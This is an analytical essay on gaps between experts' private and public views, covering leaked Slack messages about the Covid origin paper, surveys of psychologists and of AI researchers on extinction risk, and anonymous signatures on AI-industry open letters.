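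The errors about scaling and linguistics in the NLP survey are consistent with pressure to conform. Large companies were spending heavily on scale, so a researcher who doubted it might well have kept quiet. But the same companies published the most talked-about papers, and a view can seem popular because its supporters are loud, even if nobody is afraid to contradict them. Michael and colleagues didn't ask respondents whether they had ever held back an opinion, or why, so the results show that the field's public conversation misrepresented its views, but not whether pressure was the cause.

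The near-correct guesses about colleagues' views on catastrophe make it unlikely that researchers who took the risk seriously in 2022 stayed silent because they thought they were alone. But they don't prove that researchers spoke candidly. A researcher who knew that about a third of her colleagues shared her worry could still have kept quiet because her employer, funder or supervisor did not want to hear about it.

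## Private messages and self-reported silence in other expert fields

An anonymous survey can show that a field's private opinions differ from its public ones, but readers can't use it to compare an individual researcher's private and public statements. When private messages become public, readers can sometimes compare what a named person told her colleagues with what she published around the same time. Because the same person made both statements, a gap between them can't be explained by differences between the people who answer surveys and the people who speak in public.

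Private messages usually come to light because somebody already suspected the people who wrote them, so they can make such gaps look more common than they are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 research teams publish something more confident than they privately believe. If journalists and politicians obtain the messages of the 20 most suspect teams and find that ten of them did this, half of those 20 teams have misled their readers, compared with 5% of all teams.

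Private messages also have an audience. People show off to their colleagues, exaggerate, and argue for ideas they are only trying out.

### What the virologists told one another

On 1 February 2020, Kristian Andersen of Scripps Research and Andrew Rambaut of the University of Edinburgh began discussing the origin of the new coronavirus in a private channel on Slack, a workplace chat service. Edward Holmes and Robert Garry soon joined them. The virus's furin cleavage site, a short genetic insertion that helps it enter human cells, puzzled them most. On 17 March, the four and W. Ian Lipkin published their conclusions in *The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2* (Andersen, Rambaut and colleagues, 2020).

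The table follows Andersen, the corresponding author. The February messages come from a log that the campaign group U.S. Right to Know (2023) put online, and the June messages come from a batch that Senator Rand Paul's office released on 21 July 2026. Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News' *Coronavirus evolved naturally and is not a laboratory construct, genetic study shows* quotes his public statement about the paper. The testimony and the sentence from the paper are quoted from Pielke's *We Just Need to Re-Convince Ourselves It's Coincidence*.

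| Date | Setting | Andersen's position |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2020, 9.44 | Private | "accidental escape is in fact highly likely", though nobody can prove it either way |
| 2 February 2020, 11.47 | Private | Escape and natural origin start out equally likely; the furin site moves him "slightly more towards accidental release" |
| 17 March 2020 | Published paper | "we do not believe that any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible" |
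| On publication | Public statement | "we can firmly determine that SARS-CoV-2 originated through natural processes" |
| 11 June 2020 | Private | Still believes the virus is natural, but has "less confidence" in the paper's claim |
| 11 July 2023 | Testimony to Congress | By the final version, he no longer thought it plausible that the virus came from laboratory culture |

His private position changed noticeably within two hours on 2 February, so quoting only one message from that morning can make him sound more or less suspicious than he was.

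### Suppressed doubt or changed minds

The best evidence for suppressed doubt is a private message about the origin of Covid-19, in which Andrew Rambaut was unusually explicit about which answer would cause the least trouble. He expected an uproar if anyone serious accused China of even an accidental release. He suggested saying that, without evidence of engineering, he and his colleagues couldn't distinguish natural evolution from a lab escape and so were "content with ascribing it to natural processes". Kristian Andersen agreed that this was very reasonable, but said he hated it when politics entered science.

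According to the Washington Examiner's *Fauci dismissed lab leak theory even as advisers privately doubted*, Andersen was still telling colleagues that an accidental leak was possible after he and his co-authors had submitted the paper to *Nature* on 17 February. In late March, Garry told ABC News that they had formed the team because of speculation and conspiracy theories. The Nation's *Unredacted NIH E-mails Show Efforts to Rule Out a Lab Origin* points out that his account left out that several of the authors had themselves suspected a laboratory origin.

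The authors may instead have changed their minds. Andersen testified that he had, and he denied in writing, as quoted in The Nation, that Anthony Fauci, then a senior US health official, had orchestrated the paper to cover up a laboratory origin. Six weeks is long enough to change one's mind about a new virus. In the June log from Senator Rand Paul's office, Andersen told his co-authors that he had been "highly skewed towards 'natural'" when they wrote the paper. They had read his earlier messages, so he had little to gain by deceiving them about this.

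Some new evidence did arrive in those weeks. On 2 February, Garry found that some strains of a mouse coronavirus have a furin site while others don't, a sign that such sites can come and go in nature. The authors later attributed much of their change of mind to a coronavirus found in pangolins, which was reportedly up to 99 per cent similar to the human one. U.S. Right to Know objects in its *Visual timeline* that they saw within minutes that the pangolin virus was only about 90 per cent similar, too distant to be the ancestor.

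On 1 February Andersen had already judged the part of the virus that binds to human cells to be consistent with evolution. The pangolin virus could still be evidence that this part arises naturally, but he was bothered by the furin site, which the pangolin finding did little to explain.

Not all of the paper's claims conflict with the private messages. It states that the virus was not "a laboratory construct or a purposefully manipulated virus". Someone could believe that and still suspect that a natural virus had escaped from a laboratory that was studying it, which was much of what worried Andersen in February. Only the broader sentence about "any type of laboratory-based scenario" rules out such an escape.

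Andersen probably did come to favour a natural origin, but the paper's broadest sentence probably expressed more certainty than he had felt for most of the time he worked on it. The chat log can't show how much of his change of view came from evidence, partly because the authors often left the chat to talk by phone or video.

The June messages are weaker evidence about March than they may appear. Andersen listed things that had shifted his view since publication, including a cattle coronavirus that had acquired a furin site in laboratory culture. He and Holmes then exchanged odds of 70/30 and 80/20, and Holmes soon changed his to 90/10. Nobody in the log explains the numbers, but the senator's office takes the smaller one in each pair as the chance of a laboratory origin, which fits the rest of the conversation. A 30 per cent chance is hard to call implausible, so by June Andersen's private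 view no longer matched the published sentence. That doesn't show he was insincere when he signed it. Pielke concludes that the authors "still did not believe what they had written", but on the day of the exchange Holmes wrote that the evidence *against* a laboratory escape had grown since the paper.

People who release private messages also choose what to emphasise. The press release from Senator Rand Paul's office, *Slack Messages Reveal Proximal Origin Authors Privately Doubted the Science*, mentions Andersen's 30 per cent and his reduced confidence. It leaves out his statement in the same conversation that he "still believe[d] this is a natural virus". Pielke takes his title from a message Rambaut wrote in September 2021, after the leak of a grant proposal to insert furin sites into bat coronaviruses, saying that the group needed to "re-convince ourselves it is coincidence". Minutes earlier,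 Rambaut had written that if they found anything suspicious, they had better say so.

Later that morning he suggested staying off email, or curating some emails for freedom-of-information requests. An email that its author expects journalists to read is closer to a public statement than to a private one.

### Asking the wider field

In June 2020 Andersen told his co-authors he was surprised that most scientists he spoke to thought a connection with the laboratory was likely. In *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2024) asked experts a similar question in an anonymous survey. They invited 1,138 people, mainly virologists and epidemiologists, and got usable answers from 168 (15 per cent) in 47 countries. They designed the survey so that even they couldn't link answers to names, and left out countries that Freedom House rates "not free",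 including China and Russia.

On average, the experts gave a natural origin a 77 per cent chance and a research accident 21 per cent. Four in five thought a natural origin more likely than not, and one in five put the chance of some other origin at 50 per cent or more. Virologists' and epidemiologists' estimates didn't differ significantly, although virologists have more to lose if the public blames virus research.

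The survey makes it unlikely that support for a natural origin is mostly a public pretence, at least among the kind of experts who replied. It also suggests that the field as a whole is less certain than the paper's broadest sentence implies. But it can't show what the five authors believed four years earlier, when they had less evidence, or whether Andersen's acquaintances in 2020 were unusual. Some respondents may also have formed their opinion by trusting the paper, and such internalised conformity would not show up in an anonymous survey. Nor does the survey establish where the virus came from, since a majority of experts can be wrong.

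Snyderman and Rothman's older *Survey of Expert Opinion on Intelligence and Aptitude Testing* had a similar purpose. Critics of intelligence tests often gave the impression that many experts shared their doubts, but rarely offered much evidence, and Snyderman and Rothman wanted to find out whether it was true. In September 1984, they posted a questionnaire to 1,020 psychologists, education researchers and other specialists. They received 661 completed forms, or 65 per cent, and telephoned 40 of the people who had never replied. Most of the 40 said they were too busy or not qualified. On the questions that enough of them answered to allow a comparison, their answers didn't differ significantly from the rest.

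The specialists surveyed in 1984 generally supported the tests, though they thought them somewhat biased by race and class. On the most contentious question, the source of the difference in average scores between Black and white Americans, 45 per cent chose a mixture of genes and environment and 15 per cent chose environment alone. Another 24 per cent thought the data couldn't support any reasonable opinion, and 14 per cent didn't answer. Snyderman and Rothman stressed that consensus does not settle questions of fact.

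The survey forms were confidential but carried identification numbers for sending reminders, so a nervous respondent had some reason to be careful. More importantly, *The IQ Controversy, the Media and Public Policy* (Snyderman and Rothman, 1988) compared the answers with news coverage, not with what the same experts said in public. Journalists may have quoted critics more often because critics were more willing to talk or made for better stories, which could give the public the wrong idea of the profession even if every expert spoke honestly.

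### Professors who say they hold back

Researchers can also ask people directly whether they keep quiet. For *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (2024), Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues interviewed 41 scholars and used the interviews to draw up ten conclusions that people in the field considered taboo. In late 2021 they invited 4,603 psychology professors to take an anonymous online survey, and 470 answered at least part of it. The professors rated, from 0 to 100, how confident they were that each conclusion was true and how reluctant they would be to share their beliefs about it in a professional setting such as a conference.

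| Conclusion, shortened | Average confidence that it is true | Average reluctance to share one's view |
|---|---|---|
| Biological sex is binary for the vast majority of people | 66 | 43 |
| Men and women differ psychologically because of evolution | 66 | 34 |
| Academia discriminates against Black people | 59 | 42 |
| The social sciences discriminate against conservatives | 52 | 35 |
| Gender bias is not the main reason for the shortage of women in science and technology | 45 | 38 |
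| Genes explain at least 10 per cent of race differences in IQ scores | 29 | 40 |
| Demographic diversity often makes workplaces perform worse | 21 | 26 |

The averages don't show how widely the professors disagreed. On every conclusion, some were certain it was true and others were certain it was false. For most conclusions, the standard deviation was between 28 and 32 points, close to the 29 or so that would result if answers were spread evenly from 0 to 100.

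On nine of the ten conclusions, psychologists who believed the conclusion were more reluctant to discuss it, with correlations from 0.15 to 0.50. The exception was discrimination against Black academics, where those who doubted the conclusion were more reluctant. Conference discussions may therefore give a misleading impression of what psychologists think, even if nobody says anything false.

The professors were more afraid of colleagues and strangers than of their employers. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the risk of attacks on social media at 64, ostracism by peers at 55 and dismissal at 18. Those who probably had tenure, and so were hard to fire, reported the same reluctance as the rest, perhaps because tenure doesn't protect them from social disapproval.

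Yet few respondents wanted to punish anyone. When asked about a scholar who had published one of the most taboo kinds of conclusion, they rated their support for ostracism at 15, for shaming on social media at 11 and for dismissal at 6. Clark and colleagues suggest that professors may overestimate their peers' hostility, or may be reacting to a small minority who are hostile. Fear of that minority can be realistic, since five people in a field of a thousand could organise a campaign against a speaker even if almost everyone else is tolerant.

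### How far to trust reports of silence

A professor who rates her reluctance at 70 may still speak up when the subject arises, since the survey recorded only how she said she would feel. She may also understate her reluctance, because few scholars like to see themselves as timid. Others may overstate theirs, because they would rather believe that their colleagues intimidate them than that their ideas failed to persuade, or because a reputation for being silenced wins admiration in some circles.

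Small numbers on a sliding scale also need careful interpretation. Clark and colleagues point out that only 40 per cent of professors put their risk of dismissal at exactly zero, and infer that most hold beliefs they think could increase that risk. But a professor who set the slider to 3 may have meant "practically none".

Reports of punishment can partly test whether the fear is justified. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* (Clark, Jussim and colleagues, 2023) cites a national survey in which between 4 and 11 per cent of US faculty said their college had disciplined them or threatened to discipline them over their teaching or research. That is too many to dismiss the fear as imaginary. Even a low rate wouldn't prove the fear groundless, because people who keep quiet are rarely punished for their views.

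Reluctance can also come from tact or a lack of expertise. A professor may avoid discussing group differences in intelligence because she has never studied them, or because she doesn't want to upset a colleague at dinner. She hasn't misstated her beliefs, and she may be willing to explain them if asked. A better survey would ask respondents about the last time they held back, including what they would have said, who was present and what they thought would happen.

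Private messages occasionally record experts withholding their views. In May 2020, Holmes wrote to his co-authors that a plan to sequence huge numbers of viruses and test which could infect human cells now seemed an unacceptable risk. He wasn't sure how to say so publicly "without encouraging the lab escape crowd". Andersen replied that he had said nothing for the same reason. Neither man had stated the opposite in that conversation, so the exchange shows self-censorship rather than preference falsification. It is also much more specific evidence than a score of 70.

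Another problem is that only 10 per cent of the professors invited responded. The sample resembled the target population in age, sex, academic rank and politics, but professors with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, and frightened ones less likely. Clark and colleagues suggest handing out unmarked paper forms at conferences and collecting them in sealed envelopes.

### Checking a claimed gap

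Suppose that in January the engineer texts a friend that June is hopeless, and that in March she tells her boss June is realistic. Without the dates, a reader couldn't rule out that she sent the text in April, after a supplier had let her down. A reader should also check that she meant the same thing both times, since she may have been talking about the full product in January and a basic version in March. The surveys of intelligence researchers show how easy it is to make this mistake. The questions, scales and people all differed between 1984, when 45 per cent of specialists chose a mixture of causes, and 2021, when psychologists' average confidence was 29, so the apparent large shift in opinion may not be real.

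If the dates are clear and the claim is the same, the next step is to find out what she learned in between. Perhaps the company hired six more engineers in February. It also matters whether the hires addressed the problem she had complained about, since more engineers wouldn't help if the obstacle was a missing part. The most useful evidence would be another text to the same friend in March, saying either that the new engineers had made June possible or that she had told the boss what he wanted to hear. The same checks apply to private messages among AI staff.

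## What AI researchers say in anonymous surveys

Two large 2024 surveys of AI researchers seem to contradict each other. In one, half of the researchers gave AI at least a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction or something comparably bad. In the other, only 3 per cent named existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future, as their greatest worry about AI. Anyone comparing researchers' anonymous views with their public ones first has to work out what these answers mean.

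### One chance in ten

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys since 2016 of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports the latest results. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024, so they don't show how researchers have reacted to anything since.

According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at one of six conferences or journals in 2023. It received 2,052 responses, or 10 per cent, and 1,580 remained after it removed those from people it had invited by mistake.

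In the most quoted question, AI Impacts asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The average answer was 18.3 per cent and the median was 10 per cent. Some respondents were randomly given one of two narrower versions instead. One covered only outcomes caused by humans' inability to control AI, and the other only outcomes within the next 100 years. Across all three versions, 51 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

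*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a median of only 5 per cent for the general question in a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. The median doubled over the next 14 months, but the average rose only from 16.2 to 18.3. When people answer in round numbers, a few changed answers can move the median a lot. Suppose 48 of 100 researchers say 10 per cent or more and the other 52 say 5 or less, with many at exactly 5, so that the median is 5. If three researchers move from 5 to 10, the median doubles, although the other 97 have not changed their answers.

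The question also covers more than extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts that headlines about the 2023 results announced a 5 per cent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods, Grace concedes that nobody knows how much of the probability respondents assign to literal extinction. She thinks extinction may account for a small part, since some respondents wrote in other disasters, and AI researchers often seem more concerned about those.

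The respondents also disagree about what to do. When asked which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 per cent chose a faster one, 29 per cent the current one and 34 per cent a slower one. The share who wanted a much slower pace rose from 5 to 9 per cent between the two surveys. Support for more safety research was much broader, at 72 per cent.

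AI Impacts thinks the survey probably under-represents researchers at the frontier companies, which build the most advanced systems, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. The results are therefore least reliable for researchers whose employers have the most at stake in what they say.

### Three in a hundred

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) did not ask respondents for probabilities. They work in a University College London department that studies science and technology as social activities, and they think that asking researchers for forecasts hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 randomly chosen authors of recent AI preprints and analysed 4,260 responses. About three quarters of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations.

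One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 replies into categories, assigning up to three to each reply. The most common was malicious use (10.6 per cent), followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the effect on jobs (7.1). Existential risk accounted for 3 per cent. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude from this and the prominence of everyday harms that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology rather than a potential superintelligence.

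The 3 per cent figure depends partly on how the answers were sorted. A separate category, "alignment and control", covered worries about whether AI will follow human values and stay under human control, and it accounted for 4 per cent. Some of those people may have had a catastrophe in mind. But even if all of them did, the combined figure would be at most 7 per cent, well below the figure for malicious use.

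### Why both can be true of the same person

Suppose somebody asks the engineer what worries her most about the June date. She says testing, because the testers are already two weeks behind. When asked how likely the main supplier is to go bankrupt before June, she says 10 per cent. A bankruptcy would do far more damage than slow testing, but the testing is a problem now and she can do something about it.

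An AI researcher can likewise put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10 per cent and still worry most about fake videos. If the same people had answered both surveys and the results had been the same, at least 48 per cent of them would have put that chance at 10 per cent or more while naming something else as their main worry.

AI Impacts found a similar pattern in its own survey, among the same researchers who produced the alarming median. Portfolio reports that 83 per cent of them thought AI's help in spreading false information over the next thirty years deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77 per cent thought the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, compared with 46 per cent for powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

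Another UCL result is harder to reconcile with the AI Impacts survey. 87 per cent of UCL's respondents said that AI's benefits outweigh its risks or that the two are about equal. If the two groups of researchers hold similar views, at least 38 per cent must believe this and also see at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, so they would have to expect enormous benefits.

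O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which 41 per cent saw both high risks and high benefits. But other researchers probably didn't think about extinction when they weighed risks against benefits, because nothing in the question reminded them of it. And some may have written "10 per cent" on the AI Impacts form without believing it in a way that would affect their other opinions.

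### Who can see the answers and who is asking

In both surveys, respondents' colleagues and employers see only totals and unsigned comments, but the people running a survey may know more.

The AI Impacts survey is closer to confidential than to strictly anonymous. AI Impacts writes to each researcher individually, sends reminders and pays respondents, recently about $50 each. It has also compared the people who took part with those who didn't. To do this, it has to track who has answered, so respondents depend on it to keep their names separate from their answers.

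The UCL team emailed its invitations through Qualtrics, a commercial survey platform that lets organisers either store or discard the link between an email address and an answer. Respondents cannot check which option the organisers chose. They had some reason to trust the team, because a university panel had reviewed the study's ethics and the team used only answers from people who had clicked "yes" on a consent form. But the team also asked about gender, sector and country. Outside China and India, fewer than 300 respondents were spread across 45 low- and middle-income countries, or about six in each. A researcher in one of these countries could reasonably suspect that her answers would identify her.

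Respondents may also want to please the people who run the survey. O'Donovan and colleagues describe AI Impacts as an organisation with a focus on existential risk, and a respondent who knows this might raise her estimate a little. In 2024 at least four respondents had Grace in mind, since they mentioned her by her first name in their comments, and two of them said they were familiar with her. Four out of 1,580 is too few to change the median much.

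Grace has some evidence that the sponsor doesn't affect who takes part. In 2022 she tried different combinations of names and logos on the invitations, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation known for its warnings about AI. Response rates didn't differ systematically. She says this wasn't a careful experiment, because she was also changing other parts of the invitation. And it measured only how many people replied. A better test would randomly vary the sponsor's name and compare the answers.

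The UCL team also has opinions, and presents the 3 per cent as a corrective to AI safety's attention to long-term, speculative risks. A respondent who looked up the team before answering might have emphasised social harms. If sponsors influenced respondents, they probably pushed the results of the two surveys further apart.

### Dietterich's refusal and Grace's reply

Some researchers refuse to answer. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist and former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), objected to the way AI Impacts framed its questions and declined to take part in the 2023 survey. O'Donovan and colleagues similarly object that asking for the probability of a catastrophe treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and leaves them no room to describe risk in other terms.

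If many others who dislike talk of extinction also stay away, those who remain will look more worried than the field as a whole.

Grace replies that most people could not have refused for this reason, because the 2023 invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress. Researchers who opened the survey could look at three pages of questions before having to answer any, and only the third mentioned extinction. About 15 per cent of those who looked at questions left without answering. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 per cent reached the end, so few quit when extinction came up.

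She accepts that some people don't respond because of their opinions. A tiny informal poll suggested that they might make up 10 per cent of non-respondents, which she thinks is too high. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link where they could explain why they hadn't taken part. Twelve people did, and two of them said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as campaigns to slow AI down or less attention to present-day problems.

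Even the higher figure would not change the results much. Of every 100 people AI Impacts invited in 2024, about 10 answered. Suppose 9 of the other 90 refused on principle and would all have given a probability below 10 per cent, while the remaining 81 resembled the people who answered. The share giving 10 per cent or more would then be 46 per cent instead of 51. Grace is right that this effect is small, but it would bring the median back below 10 per cent.

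The 81 who were merely busy are a bigger uncertainty, since people who worry about AI may be more willing to spend 15 minutes on a survey about its future. If researchers who would say 10 per cent or more were one and a half times as likely to respond as the rest, their true share would be 41 per cent, and if they were twice as likely, it would be 34 per cent. It would fall to 10 per cent only if they were more than nine times as likely to respond, with about half of them responding and only one in twenty of the rest.

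That is hard to believe, because the invitation didn't mention risk. The largest demographic difference in response rates that AI Impacts discusses is between women and men, and women responded at about two thirds of the overall rate. So the true share of AI researchers who would give a figure of at least 10 per cent is probably somewhat below a half, and very unlikely to be tiny.

### Counting responses and paying for them

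Grace also compares her response rate with UCL's, but the two teams count differently. AI Impacts puts its own 2023 rate at 15 per cent and UCL's at 4 per cent, while O'Donovan and colleagues put the rate for their UCL survey at 7.6 per cent (see table).

| Share of people invited who... | AI Impacts, 2023 | UCL, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| started the survey | 15% | 7.6% |
| reached the end | 14% | 5.3% |
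| ended up in the analysis | about 14% | 4.3% |

The 15 per cent and the 4 per cent therefore come from different rows. AI Impacts still had a higher response rate by every measure, although its rate had dropped to 10 per cent by the end of 2024. UCL offered no payment, and almost a third of those who started its survey did not finish.

Most people invited to either survey did not respond. A commenter in the forum thread *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* estimated that AI Impacts had spent about $138,000 on paying respondents in 2023, and suggested inviting only about 4,000 people and offering each a larger sum, such as $100. If 35 per cent accepted, AI Impacts would get 1,400 responses for about the same cost. The margin of error from chance would grow from at most 1.9 to at most 2.6 percentage points, a trivial increase compared with the 10 or 17 points that uneven response could plausibly account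 for.

$100 might not persuade that many well-paid researchers. But paying a random group much more than the others would be informative even if it only partly worked, because the extra respondents' answers would show whether reluctant respondents are less worried than eager ones. Grace mentions this as a way to improve the survey.

### Answers from people who have hardly thought about it

The best evidence that worried researchers didn't skew the results by being more likely to take part comes from respondents who had thought little about the subject. In 2023 AI Impacts asked people how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3 per cent chose "a great deal". Those who chose "very little" or "a little", meaning they had discussed it a few times at most, gave a median probability of 5 per cent for extinction or disempowerment, the same as everyone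 else. People who had thought so little about the subject are unlikely to have taken part because they were worried about it.

This is a good argument against one kind of bias, but it also means some respondents gave a number for something they had hardly considered. Those who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher numbers, so hasty answers don't seem to have inflated the result, though both groups could still be wrong.

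Small changes in wording also affect answers more than they would if people were reporting settled beliefs. In 2023 the median answer was 5 per cent for the general extinction question and 10 per cent for one of the narrower versions. The narrower versions asked about a disaster caused by loss of control, or one within 100 years, and neither can be more likely than a disaster of any kind at any time. Different people answered the two versions, and medians can jump between round numbers, so the gap could be an accident of rounding.

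Rounding can't explain the gap between the answers about timing. The 2024 respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the answer was 2098. The definitions differ somewhat, but an occupation consists of tasks, so a 56-year delay is very hard to defend.

The format of the answer can matter even more. Grace discusses an experiment by Karger and colleagues that asked some people to give their estimates as "1 in X", after showing them examples of rare events such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning. These people gave probabilities of human extinction nearly a million times lower than people who answered in the usual way.

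Grace doubts that this undermines her results. She argues that someone who thinks the chance is one in a million and feels obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. She also points out that many respondents gave figures far above 5, which can't all be clumsy ways of saying "almost never". Both points are reasonable, but they depend on respondents having a number in mind and only struggling to express it. The lightning example may have suggested a low number to people who had none, and a box for entering a percentage may suggest a higher one.

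Grace says that even rough guesses are enough to disprove the common assumption that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. She doesn't claim that the forecasts are reliable. The survey is good evidence against that assumption, but its exact median deserves less trust, because anonymity can't reveal a settled belief that a respondent doesn't have. A respondent who types 10 per cent in December and tells a journalist in January that talk of extinction is silly may simply have reacted to two different questions.

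### Smaller and more selective surveys

A survey at Harvard shows how much the answers depend on who gives them. The organisers of a public event on AI and existential risk asked the audience a question adapted from AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the 40 to 60 per cent range, compared with 5 per cent among AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to self-selection, since people who attend such an event are likely to be interested in the danger already. The question was also worded slightly differently and offered ranges instead of a blank box, and more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys.

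People who work on AI risk professionally gave lower estimates than the Harvard audience. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk, surveyed shortly before a summit they were due to attend, gave a median estimate of 25 per cent for the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The figure covers only those who agreed to have their answers made public. Many of them presumably chose their careers because they thought the risk was high, so their median doesn't represent the opinion of AI researchers in general.

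The AAAI's survey of 475 of its members concerned a different dispute. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, and 77 per cent would rather design systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits than pursue general intelligence directly. These answers don't show how likely the members think a catastrophe is, since someone can doubt that today's methods will lead to general intelligence and still fear whatever comes after them. Because their own professional association was asking, the members may also have considered what a responsible member ought to say.

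Experts in a Delphi study can influence one another even if their answers are anonymous, because they answer in several rounds and normally see a summary of the group's answers before each new round. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts in late 2025. The experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if business continued as usual, and that five still would if people took practical precautions. As with reciprocal scoring, we can't tell from the final answers whether an expert who moved towards the group had really changed her mind.

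The Delphi figures are also less similar to AI Impacts' than they seem. The Delphi study's examples of a catastrophe include more than a million deaths, but also a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which a single severe hurricane can cause. Predicting a 10 per cent chance of such a loss is a far milder claim than predicting a 10 per cent chance of extinction.

Media polls need the most caution. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI. Playtech's Romanian account of the poll, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, reports that 39.2 per cent wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems and another 15.7 per cent wanted a temporary halt. Its headline figure is the almost 40 per cent who want a slowdown. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic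 risk* (Sandle, 2026), which probably describes the same poll, reports that more than half favour slowing or stopping, which matches the sum of the two figures.

With 103 respondents, either percentage could be off by nearly ten points through chance alone, even if Cybernews had picked them at random from the whole field. Cybernews also asked what should happen to the most advanced systems, while AI Impacts asked which pace would make people most optimistic. The difference between the combined 55 per cent in the Cybernews poll and the 34 per cent who preferred a slower pace in AI Impacts' survey therefore doesn't show that opinion shifted by 21 points in two years. Opinion may well have moved, since warnings from current and former employees of AI companies were in the news when Cybernews ran its poll.

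## Comparing the surveys with what AI researchers say under their own names

Most of what AI researchers have said publicly about catastrophe is in open letters, or in estimates that a few famous people have given to journalists. Both are hard to compare with an anonymous survey. A survey respondent can type any number from 0 to 100, but someone who receives an open letter can only sign it or not. People who don't sign leave no record of what they think.

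### What the signers signed

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signers agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Time reported that hundreds of AI scientists and other experts had signed, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The list also includes a congressman, an Apollo astronaut and the musician Grimes. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisers verified signers by email or personal contact.

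In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They mentioned human extinction among several risks, but their demands concerned free speech. They wanted companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, set up anonymous channels for raising concerns, and not retaliate against people who speak out. Some wrote that they feared retaliation. Of the five who still worked at an AI company, four (all at OpenAI) signed anonymously, compared with two of the eight who had left. Thirteen people are too few to prove much, but the difference is what one would expect if they were afraid of their employers.

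The Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, launched a stronger statement in October 2025. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) reports that the signers called for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it. Even prominent supporters described the statement differently. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was not a ban "in the usual sense", while the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that experts want to ban superintelligence. The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reports more than 800 signers at the launch, and the institute has since counted 134,015. The signers include people who are not AI researchers, such as Prince Harry and Steve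 Bannon, so the total doesn't show what AI researchers think.

"Pacing the Frontier", from July 2026, is the most useful of these letters for comparison because only employees of frontier AI companies could sign it. Its signatories asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not yet ask anyone to use those tools.

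### Who hid their names

The table also includes a February 2026 letter on a different subject, in which employees of Google and OpenAI asked their companies to refuse the Pentagon's demands to use their AI for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous killing. Engadget reported that about half the signers withheld their names. The figures for anonymous signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" come from akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list from the day of publication, and the later total comes from Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

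| Letter | Signers | Anonymous | Signers' employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk, May 2023 | Hundreds | Signers listed by name | Heads of three leading companies signed |
| Right to Warn, June 2024 | 13 | 6 (46%) | Signers criticised them |
| Superintelligence, October 2025 | Over 800 at launch, later 134,015 | No anonymous option in the announcement | Mostly outside the AI industry |
| Pentagon demands, February 2026 | Over 450 | About half | Signers pressed them to resist the government |
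| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | 1,134 on the first day, 1,324 by 2 August | 267 (24%) on the first day | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

People withheld their names about half as often when their employers were likely to approve. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that, according to Sam Altman, OpenAI helped shape the wording of "Pacing the Frontier", so an OpenAI employee who signed it was hardly defying the company. But the letters also differ in subject, and those who signed the Pentagon letter had to worry about the government as well as their employer.

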